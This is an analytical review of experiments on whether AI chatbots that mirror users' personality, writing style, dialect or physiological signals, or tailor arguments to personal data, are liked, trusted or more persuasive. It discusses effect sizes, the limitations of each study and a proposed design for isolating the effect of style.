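*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which each participant chatted with two versions of an OpenAI model and then rated both. The first (89 people analysed) compared an anxious version with a calm one, and the second (97 people) compared an extroverted version with an introverted one.

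In the third, 100 people first filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One chatbot was given the participant's own scores as its personality, and the other was given the inverse. Scores ran from −2 to +2, so someone with +2 for openness and −1 for agreeableness met one chatbot with the same scores and another with −2 and +1.

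The researchers measured affiliation, or how close people felt to each chatbot. Participants rated how far they agreed with six statements: the chatbot was similar to them, it was different from them, it felt distant, it understood them, they had enjoyed the chat, and they would chat again. The affiliation score was the average of these ratings, with "different" and "distant" reversed.

In the third experiment, 64% of participants felt closer to the mirror than to the inverse. The effect size was d = 0.57, which here means the average gap between a person's two scores was 0.57 times the standard deviation of those gaps.

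The first two experiments tested whether people's own traits predicted which version they felt closer to. The more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious chatbot relative to the calm one (d = 0.57, converted from a correlation). The same held for extroversion and the extroverted chatbot (d = 0.44). On average, though, participants felt much closer to the calm chatbot (0.61 on a scale from −2 to +2) than to the anxious one (−0.20), so anxious people didn't necessarily like the anxious chatbot best. Introverts felt no closer to the introverted chatbot than extroverts did.

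A simpler explanation for the third result is that the mirroring chatbot was more pleasant to talk to. People tend to rate themselves as agreeable and emotionally stable, so the inverse of a typical participant is irritable and anxious. The inverse chatbot wrote more negative messages than the mirroring one (d = 0.74) and fewer positive ones (d = 1.0). Agreeable participants, whose inverse was a disagreeable chatbot, favoured the mirroring chatbot more strongly than others did. This objection applies less to the extroversion experiment, because people liked its two chatbot versions about equally on average, and extroverts still felt closer to the extroverted one.

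The affiliation score also favours a chatbot that mirrors the user, because two of its six items are directly about similarity. A participant who noticed the resemblance but didn't care about it would still give that chatbot a higher score. However, the six ratings tended to rise and fall together, and the total correlated closely (0.89) with an established measure of connection in conversations.

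Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. Castiello and colleagues find it striking that people still responded as if the chatbot had a psychology to compare with their own. But in the first two experiments, and apparently in the third, participants were told that the goal was to see whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which invited them to set aside what they knew.

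### A chatbot that adjusts its phrasing every turn

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people in the United States chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For half of them, the chatbot kept the same style throughout, following an instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the other half, Brandt's adaptive system gave the model a new style instruction before every reply, based on the function words in the participant's last five messages. One such instruction was to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants didn't know which version they had.

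People who talked to the style-matching version were less satisfied than those who talked to the fixed version (d = 0.35). They also gave it a lower rating for seeming to adapt to their way of talking, 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14 for the fixed version (d = 0.48). The matching version also seemed less personalized and less humanlike. Differences in trust and rapport were not statistically significant.

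The evidence that matching did harm is fairly weak. If style made no difference, a satisfaction gap this large would occur about 0.9% of the time (p = 0.009). But the experiment had seven main outcomes, and none of them meets the threshold set by a strict correction for seven tests, which is p below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The result is more convincing as evidence that this kind of matching brought no large benefit.

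The "adaptive" chatbot also may not have adapted much more than the fixed one. Average language style matching (LSM), the similarity score for function words, did not differ significantly between the two versions, though the fixed version's score declined over the conversation while the adaptive version's held steadier. Language models drift toward a user's wording even without instructions to do so, so the fixed version was probably adapting too. Participants were therefore comparing a chatbot that drifted on its own with one that received a new style instruction every turn, rather than a matching chatbot with a non-matching one.

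Brandt and Wang suggest that the changing instructions made the chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept breaking character, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this directly. The extra instructions may also have made the replies worse. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and the satisfaction questions covered the quality of its replies and how helpful it was.

### Why the two results can both be right

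Castiello and colleagues gave each chatbot one personality and kept it for the whole conversation. In the first two experiments, they also limited the model's memory to the last eight turns, partly to keep it from drifting toward the participant's language. Brandt and Wang, by contrast, were trying to increase that kind of adaptation. Castiello and colleagues' chatbots could therefore resemble a participant in personality without copying the participant's phrasing.

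The resemblance also came partly from what the chatbots talked about. The extroverted chatbot's most distinctive words included "adventure" and "climbing", and the introverted one's included "quiet" and "reading". An extrovert may have liked the first chatbot because it talked about climbing, regardless of its tone. Function words such as "the" give users much less to like, because few people notice how often someone uses them. If matching them has any effect, it must happen without the user recognising a shared interest or temperament.

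The studies also compared mirroring with different alternatives. Castiello and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, so people may simply have disliked a chatbot whose personality was opposite to their own. In that case, people would prefer a matching chatbot to an opposite one, but not to one with the ordinary friendly style that Brandt and Wang used for comparison. Brandt and Wang's comparison is also closer to the choice a company faces when it designs a chatbot.

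The effect sizes are not directly comparable either, so a d of 0.57 in one experiment is not necessarily a larger effect than a d of 0.35 in the other. In the mirror experiment, everyone rated both chatbots, so d measures the average gap between a person's two ratings relative to how much that gap varied from person to person. In the style-matching experiment, different people rated each version, so d measures the gap between the versions' average ratings relative to how much ratings varied from person to person.

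### Matching the user without losing the character

If abrupt changes of style are the problem, a chatbot could adapt more slowly. Brandt used chat logs from the Kagami study to simulate this. Under full mimicry, the chatbot's next style is simply the user's current style. Under smoothing, it is a blend:

new style = (1 − α) × chatbot's previous style + α × user's current style

Suppose the chatbot's informality score is 2, the user's jumps to 8, and α, the weight given to the user's score, is 0.3. Full mimicry moves the chatbot to 8, while smoothing moves it to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. One of the policies that did well combined smoothing with a cap on how far the style could move in one turn.

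| Policy | Match with user | Stability from turn to turn | Turns with a jump in formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mimicry | 1.000 | 0.542 | 25.4% |
| Smoothing with a cap | 0.829 | 0.878 | 9.2% |
| Fixed style | 0.079 | 1.000 | 0% |

The first two columns of numbers measure similarity, where 1 means an identical style and 0 an unrelated one. Smoothing with a cap reduced the match by about a sixth but made the style much more stable. In Brandt's example, a user who has been writing formally suddenly types "lol ok nvm. u good?" The mimicking chatbot answers "yo im good!" and asks "wassup". The smoothed one begins with "Haha, of course" and continues in complete sentences.

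These figures describe the styles the software aimed for, which a model may not achieve. When real models wrote the replies, the trade-off was less favourable. With GPT-4.1 nano, smoothing with a cap raised stability by 0.13 and lowered the match by 0.08. In the live Kagami study, the mimicking chatbot's stability was 0.20, compared with 0.54 in simulation, which fits the idea that users found it erratic.

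Smoothing doesn't keep a chatbot close to its original persona either. It slowed the drift, but the smoothed style's similarity to that persona was 0.11, barely above full mimicry's 0.08. One of Brandt's variants addresses this by pulling the style back whenever it strays too far from the persona. No users rated any of the smoothed versions, so we don't know whether people would like them better.

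### Does a more humanlike manner earn trust?

In *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, a post about their experiments, Castiello's team suggests that mirroring a person's psychology could make them trust an AI more and see it as more caring and empathetic. But none of the six questions in the experiments was about trust. The project received funding from OneReach.ai, which makes the chatbot platform it used, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

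Earlier studies of matching an agent's personality to the user's have had mixed results. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which drivers liked and trusted an assistant more when its personality matched theirs. It also cites a 2023 study in which matching a virtual human's vocal extroversion to the participant's did not make the virtual human more attractive or its mental health intervention more effective.

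*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which measured trust with money. In it, 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chatted with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some versions were presented as humanlike, with a name, emojis, an informal tone and varying response times. Others were instructed to be more sociable by showing warmth and empathy, asking follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. The rest had both sets of features or neither.

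Each participant then received 100 points, which could be exchanged for a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. Sending more points therefore showed more trust that the chatbot would return a fair share.

The version with both sets of features seemed more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but people sent it almost as many points as they sent the plainest version (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than d = 0.20 in either direction. The humanlike version held people's attention better, since they sent it more messages (d = 0.25).

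This is good evidence that a friendlier, more humanlike chatbot doesn't automatically win trust. Still, participants knew that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which gave them a reason to be cautious however warm it was. Trusting a chatbot with money is also different from believing what it says about a medicine. Adapting to the user's style was only one of several features that made the chatbot friendlier and more humanlike, so its own effect could have been positive, negative or zero. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots. Because of an upload error, the team did not formally register its analysis plan before collecting data.

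The average may also hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had the humanlike presentation but not the added sociability, so adapting to the user's style can't explain their reaction. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory.

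In the US sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, people rated chatbots lower on likability and trust when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user. Such claims are content rather than style, but a chatbot told to sound like a close friend could easily start making them.

### When the matched style is a dialect

Imitation is riskier when the style belongs to a group. African American English has its own systematic grammar. In "She be working late", for example, "be" means that she regularly works late. Many speakers have faced prejudice for using it, and they choose when to use it depending on the occasion and who they are with.

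*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speakers of African American English would prefer a chatbot that used it. The study started with 100 written dialogues in settings such as healthcare and customer service. Three language models then rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English, changing the meaning as little as possible. This isolates style much better than a persona prompt does, although the heavy versions preserved the meaning less well.

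Twelve university students who regularly used African American English rated the text versions. They scored the standard English chatbot highest on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as the dialect got heavier.

Part of the problem was that the imitation was poor. The heavy versions respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn, and Finch and colleagues think this came across as exaggerated and offensive. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters remarked that most sounded like a young man. So the study shows that speakers dislike a poor imitation of their dialect, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a good one.

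The spoken versions did better. Eight raters heard the dialogues in synthetic speech and scored an African American voice reading standard English above a standard American voice on every quality. Adding a little dialect to the African American voice also made the chatbot seem warmer and more similar to the rater than the standard version. Listeners apparently valued some resemblance, as long as the wording wasn't a caricature.

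The raters read or heard finished dialogues in which the other speaker hadn't used African American English. A nurse who switches into dialect with a patient who hasn't used it might seem out of place even if the dialect is perfect. A live chatbot that followed the user's lead might be received better, or it could seem to be mocking them. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black users of AI writing tools, argues that trust depends partly on whether the language feels authentic, and that users should stay in control of what they share. A chatbot that infers someone's dialect and adopts it unasked takes away some of that control.

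### Liking is not yet persuasion

The evidence that mirroring makes people like a chatbot more is therefore modest. People feel closer to a chatbot with a steady personality like their own than to one with the opposite personality, but nobody has shown that they prefer it to a pleasant neutral one. None of the larger recent experiments found that mirroring generally increases trust, and clumsy imitation can reduce it.

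Neither Castiello and colleagues nor Brandt and Wang measured persuasion. Their chatbots did not argue for anything, and participants had no opinion to defend. Persuasion does not necessarily follow from liking. In an older experiment by Ruijten, described in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), dominant people rated a dominant computer system more positively and submissive people a submissive one, but the matching system was no more persuasive.

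## Experiments on whether a matched style changes minds or behaviour

To find out whether an adapted style persuades, researchers have to change how a chatbot talks without changing what it argues. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) came close to this in *Personalized to Persuade* by writing the arguments in advance and giving the same ones to every version of their chatbot.

The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had listed the project's risks and recommended a budget that set money aside to cover them, leaving less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they answered both questions again.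 The assistant never received participants' decisions, so it couldn't win them over by agreeing with what they had decided.

The plain version of the assistant answered in a neutral tone. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The "contextualized" version kept the neutral tone but explained its points with terms and analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The fourth version was both warm and contextualized.

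| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Contextualized | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm and contextualized | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone made the fall 7.7 points smaller and contextualization alone made it 7.6 points smaller, after adjustment for differences between the groups, such as how often people used chatbots. The version with both features reduced confidence about as much as the plain one.

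This apparent recovery is less certain than it looks in the table. Adding warmth to the contextualized assistant increased the fall in confidence by about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Warmth did have a statistically different effect with contextualization than without it (p = 0.014). But the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a single-feature effect only if that effect was about 9.5 points or larger. When a study is too small to detect effects reliably, those that reach significance tend to be overestimates, so a repeat could well find smaller ones.

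Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's hobbies may have clashed with a neutral tone but suited a friendly one. The analogies may also have diluted the arguments, since they added about 21 words to each answer but no more information about the budget. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because the warm contextualized answers were just as long.

This is good evidence that friendliness and personal references don't automatically make an AI more persuasive. It is less direct evidence about matching, because the warm style was the same for everyone and contextualization drew on people's backgrounds rather than their way of speaking. Yazan and colleagues cite a more direct test, a 2025 experiment by Basoah and colleagues in which people relied less on language models that used the participants' own sociolect (the language variety of a social group). That fits the poor reception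 of chatbots that imitated African American English.

### Matching a person's own writing

*A Match Made in Language* (2026) tested matching more directly, in a preregistered study (the researchers published their plan beforehand). The researchers used WhatsApp conversations donated by 191 Dutch adolescents aged 13 to 15 to build a profile of each participant's language, then wrote Instagram-style health messages that resembled it to varying degrees. Participants judged 22 pairs of messages, and the messages in each pair differed in one category of language.

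The results were inconclusive on whether participants preferred the more similar messages. There was moderate evidence that similar messages did not seem more effective. Unlike an ordinary significance test, the Bayesian analysis can measure evidence that there is no difference.

The researchers acknowledge a possible trade-off between making the experiment easy to interpret and matching each participant's style closely. Changing one category at a time shows what caused any difference, but the resulting messages may sound almost the same. A chatbot that copied a teenager's slang, punctuation and sentence length all at once might get a stronger reaction. The study also asked how effective the messages seemed, and a message can seem effective without changing anyone's habits. Participants consistently preferred positive, simply worded messages, so some styles appealed to them without being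 matched to anyone.

Buckley McMahon tested matching in live debates in a pilot for a bachelor's thesis. The 20 people in the analysis, largely students and peers, each debated three topics with a chatbot that matched their language and three with one that mismatched it. Their opinions moved an average of 5.7 points toward the chatbot's side when it matched their language and 7.2 points when it mismatched it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), but a study this small could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

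The two chatbots also differed in ways that could have hidden a benefit from matching. Buckley McMahon suggests that the mismatching chatbot's personas, such as the analyst who kept to evidence, may have made it sound like an expert, and that the matching chatbot's arguments may have been repetitive because it was told to reuse the participant's words.

The matching was mostly in vocabulary. The prompts asked for language style matching (LSM) scores of 0.80 in one condition and 0.25 in the other, but the chatbots averaged 0.58 and 0.52, so their function words differed only slightly. The matching chatbot scored about twice as high as the other on reuse of the participant's words (0.62 against 0.32). The pilot therefore compared a chatbot that repeated people's words with one that sounded like a policy expert.

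### Better writing for every reader

Changing a message's style can make it more persuasive even if the style isn't matched to the listener. In *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, Shin and Kim (2024) took 20 real complaints about financial firms from a US government database. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite each one in three ways, making it clearer, more coherent or more professional, while keeping its content. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 210 people imagined handling the complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. The rewritten complaints averaged 3.52 and the originals 2.78 (d = 0.39).

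Shin and Kim explain this with what they call linguistic feature alignment. People writing a complaint usually don't know what the reader values. They might use technical terms to sound professional when the reader cares about clarity. But when ChatGPT makes a text more professional, it tends to make it clearer too, so the text is more likely to have whatever quality the reader wants.

In one experiment, 400 people who had worked in finance were told to judge complaints, half of them mainly by clarity and half mainly by professionalism. Readers looking for clarity rated compensation 0.90 points more likely for complaints edited to be professional than for the originals. Readers looking for professionalism rated it 0.92 points more likely for complaints edited to be clear. The editing therefore helped even when it targeted a different quality from the one the reader was judging.

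ChatGPT knew nothing about the people who would read the complaints, so despite the name, it was not adapting to each reader. A simpler explanation for the results is that the rewrites were better written in general and most readers reward good writing. The experiments don't show that matching a reader's preference adds anything beyond that.

The compensation was hypothetical, but records of real complaints show a similar pattern. Firms offered relief more often for complaints that detection software classed as almost certainly AI-written than for those it classed as human. Shin and Kim give the rates as 56.3% and 36.5%, although the coefficients in their regression imply about 44% for the AI-written group. Customers who use ChatGPT may also have stronger cases or be more persistent, so the records alone can't establish that the writing caused the difference. Together with the experiments,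 they suggest that AI can gain an advantage from writing well, even without adapting to the listener.

### Adapting to a person's heart rate

The most favourable result for adaptation during a conversation comes from a small virtual-reality experiment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of the conversations, the model received the resting levels of these signals and data on how much they had varied during the participant's latest turn. It also had instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals.

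For the first two conversations, participants didn't know that the chatbot could use these data. They rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, access to the signals went with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point its way in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals, compared with 12 of 46 without them. (The analysis left out three conversations in which the participant started out neutral.)

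These differences are large, but they aren't effects of style alone. The chatbot could change its arguments as well as its tone, and each conversation covered a different topic. Removing the signals also meant removing the instructions to adapt. In an earlier test, four researchers compared sample replies and detected emotional adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them. The figure was 15% with only the instruction and 3% with only the signals. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't mean that the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

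The signals may have made the chatbot more persuasive simply by making it more assertive. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by giving the chatbot another participant's signals in some conversations. If it had persuaded people just as well as with the listener's own, the benefit couldn't have come from adapting to the listener.

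### Trust, persuasion and behaviour can come apart

People can dislike or distrust a chatbot and still do what it suggests. In a preregistered experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked with one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational styles.

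The chatbot's overall personality had no detectable effect on whether people donated. But people who talked with a pessimistic chatbot were in a lower mood, felt less affinity with the cause and found the chatbot less trustworthy and competent. They still tended to donate more, although the researchers had predicted that optimism would work better.

Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language creates negative feelings that make people more willing to comply. This is plausible because a gloomy appeal can make a problem seem urgent while leaving a bad impression of whoever delivers it. But the tendency to donate more is weak evidence, since the experiment averaged only 45 people per chatbot and found no overall effect of personality. Optimism and pessimism also affect what a chatbot says about a cause, so this experiment didn't isolate style either.

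*Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that varied emotional language and images. Wei and colleagues summarise the two charity studies as changing trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. The later paper describes the earlier result inconsistently. One passage says the chatbot's attitude affected trust but not donations, and another says optimistic framing made people more inclined to donate.

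In the Harborview experiment, Yazan and colleagues measured emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on the assistant) and competent trust (seeing it as honest and unbiased). Neither warmth nor contextualization detectably changed either kind. But when both kinds were considered together, people with more competent trust lost more confidence in the experts, while people with more emotional trust lost less. Someone can therefore feel at ease with a chatbot without being easier to persuade. However, participants answered the trust questions after deciding on the budget, so their decisions may have influenced their answers.

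Changes in opinion also didn't match changes in decisions. Warmth and contextualization changed how far confidence in the experts fell, but more than half of the initial approvers rejected the budget whichever assistant they met. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a few points of confidence may be too little to change a yes-or-no decision. Someone whose confidence falls from 66 to 62 may still approve, and someone whose confidence falls to 55 may already have decided to reject at 60. A style could also change decisions without changing average confidence much if it mainly affected people who were close to undecided.

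People aren't reliable judges of what persuaded them, either. In Buckley McMahon's debates, participants found the matching chatbot's arguments significantly easier to understand and the conversations less mentally demanding. They also rated it slightly higher for trust and for having persuaded them, though their opinions had shifted slightly more toward the mismatching chatbot's position. The differences in trust, perceived persuasion and opinion change could all be due to chance, but they show why asking people whether they were persuaded can't replace measuring their opinions before and after.

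The virtual-reality experiment also found a gap between how persuasive people rated the chatbot and how far their opinions moved. Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read their signals. Ratings of its persuasiveness then dropped, and the lead of the version that received signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that opinions moved any less. Because everyone was told at the same stage, the drop in ratings could partly reflect the order of the conversations. One participant whose mind hadn't changed still said of the chatbot, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid."

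A company that tested whether its chatbot was manipulative by asking users only how much they trusted it could approve a version that people disliked but obeyed. It could also reject a warm version as too influential, even though a plain one would change more minds.

### An experiment that would isolate style

Researchers could combine the best parts of these studies by starting with a fixed set of arguments, as Yazan and colleagues did, and samples of each participant's writing, as in the study of Dutch adolescents. A model would then rewrite the arguments in different styles at the same length, and independent readers would check that every version made the same claims.

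Each participant would receive the arguments either in their own style or in another participant's. This matters because some styles may work better on everyone. Suppose that Anna writes casually and Ben writes formally, and that the messages move their opinions by these amounts:

| | Casual message | Formal message |
|---|---|---|
| People who write like Anna | 9 points | 4 points |
| People who write like Ben | 7 points | 6 points |

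The casual message works better on both groups, by an average of 8 − 5 = 3 points. To find the effect of matching, the researchers would subtract the average for mismatched messages, (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5 points, from the average for matched ones, (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5, which gives 2 points. If they had given Anna's group only casual messages and Ben's group only formal ones, they couldn't have separated this benefit from the general appeal of casual writing.

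A third group would receive the arguments in the model's ordinary style, because a matched style could persuade better than a stranger's style without persuading better than the default. A fourth would receive no arguments, to show how far opinions shift on their own. The researchers would measure opinions before and after, and offer participants a real choice, such as whether to donate some of their payment. They would ask about trust and liking last, so that those questions didn't influence the choice.

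Such an experiment would have to be large. In the Harborview study, people's changes in confidence had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, a simple comparison would need roughly 2,250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point benefit from matching. Yazan and colleagues had about 100 per group. Statistical adjustments could reduce the number needed, but a pilot with 20 people has little chance of finding an effect that small.

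Researchers could also run the test in live conversation. The Harborview study used prepared arguments, a fixed answer template and a list of suggested questions to keep the content of its conversations consistent. With similar controls, a second model could rewrite each answer in the assigned style before the participant saw it.

None of these experiments did all of this, and none compared a model's adaptation with a person's. That comparison would require human writers to see the same writing samples and rewrite the same arguments as the model. If the model's versions changed more minds than theirs, and its advantage was larger for matched messages than for mismatched ones, that would be evidence that the model is better than people at adapting its style to persuade.

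## Arguments tailored to personal data: the GPT-4 debates and larger tests

An AI that knows something about its listener can change its arguments as well as its style. Tailoring a message to an individual or group to make it more persuasive is often called microtargeting. It became notorious through claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared AI with people at microtargeting in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study in which 900 people in the United States debated either GPT-4 or another person online.

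Everyone first filled in a short survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Software then randomly assigned each participant an opponent, a topic (such as whether students should wear school uniforms) and a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers, and GPT-4's prompt told it to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. Each debate had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

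The 30 topics fell into three groups of ten, according to how strong people's opinions on them tended to be. Across all three groups, the results were as follows, with a person who had no data as the baseline:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
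| Person with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data differed significantly from the baseline. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported almost the same figure, 81.7%, from 820 participants.

### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

An 81.2% rise in odds is much smaller than an 81.2% rise in probability. The odds in this experiment are

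odds = P(final rating > a) / P(final rating ≤ a)

where a is any of the ratings from 1 to 4, and higher ratings are closer to the opponent's side. Suppose that 30% of listeners who debate a person without data finish with a rating above 3. The odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.43 × 1.812 = 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78/1.78 = 44%. GPT-4 with data would therefore bring 44% of similar listeners above 3, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the probability itself had risen by 81.2%, the figure would be 54%. From a starting point of 60%, the same rise in odds leads to 73%, while an 81.2% rise in probability would lead to an impossible 109%.

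Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two opponents were not equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form. If a listener who debated GPT-4 with data were paired with a similar listener who debated a person without data, GPT-4's listener would end up agreeing more with their opponent in 64.4% of pairs, leaving out ties, and the person's listener would in 35.6%. The ratio of the two is 64.4/35.6 = 1.81.

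The 64.4% is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 came out ahead once ties are excluded, not the share of listeners it persuaded. If 40 of every 100 pairs were ties, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 39 and the person in about 21.

A simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage of 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Part of this advantage arose because participants tended to move toward the side they were arguing when they debated the other three kinds of opponent, but not when they debated GPT-4 with personal data.

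### Did the data make the difference?

Without personal data, GPT-4's lead over people could easily be chance. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) take this to suggest that personalization was crucial to GPT-4's performance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data tests this directly. The estimates imply that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812/1.219 = 1.49), but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.04).

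People with data did no better than people without it. They may not have had time to use it, because they had four minutes to read the survey answers, think of arguments and type them. They were also ordinary survey-takers rather than trained persuaders, and some had to defend a side they didn't believe in. Having to argue against their own beliefs probably doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage, which remained when Salvi and colleagues kept only the human opponents who agreed with the side they were arguing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could use personal data faster than ordinary people, but weaker evidence that it would use the data better than someone with an hour to prepare.

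GPT-4's advantage when it had personal data was clear on topics where opinions were weak or moderate. On topics where opinions were strong, the advantage was 64.2% but not statistically significant (confidence interval −14.7% to +216.1%). Each type of opponent had only 50 debates in each topic group, too few to tell whether strong opinions protect people from tailored arguments.

### Style or choice of argument

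GPT-4 wrote very differently from the human debaters. Its texts were more analytical and harder to read. The human debaters used "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and more often expressed support or appealed to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences came from GPT-4's prompt, which limited it to one or two sentences per stage and told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

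GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal data, but its writing looked much the same with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote. In a debate about school uniforms, it might talk about the cost of clothes to someone who is out of work and about classroom discipline to a conservative. This is content tailoring, so the 81.2% figure is not evidence that adapting style makes AI more persuasive.

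This explanation is plausible but untested. The text analysis measured broad features, such as pronouns, emotional words and reading difficulty, and could have missed subtler changes in style. One way to test the explanation would be to rewrite GPT-4's tailored arguments in one standard style and check whether they still worked better.

GPT-4's success also didn't depend on passing as human, since about three in four of its opponents recognised it as an AI. Participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further toward its side than those who believed they were debating a person. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or good arguments may have led them to guess that their opponent was an AI. Adjusting for these beliefs reduced the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data only slightly, to 70.2%.

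### Personal data compared with other ways to make AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested personal data on a much larger scale and found a much smaller effect. Their three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The participants were 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, or 76,977 if people who took part more than once are counted each time. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

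The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways. In the simplest, they added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's explanation of it, to the prompt. The other two also used nine more facts, such as age, education and party affiliation. In one, they fine-tuned the persuading model on conversations that included these data. In the other, they gave the data to a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several draft replies will change the listener's mind most.

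On average, personal data added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the benefit is probably real but small. No method of using the data added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 points |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 points |
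| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 points |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 points |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | 3.50 points |

The last three rows concern post-training, which is any training or adaptation after a model's initial training on text. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap between them to OpenAI's changes in post-training. In the reward model test, the software generated at least 12 drafts at each turn and sent the one that the reward model predicted would have the largest effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable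 gain.

Two strategies built around the listener were less persuasive than a basic prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views, was 1.5 points less persuasive, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, was 0.8 points less persuasive. Storytelling made no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies might work better for human persuaders, for instance because people may see AI as less empathic.

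### Why facts may matter more than fit

The prompt to use facts was the most persuasive, and it also produced the most fact-checkable claims, true or false. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among models post-trained by commercial developers.

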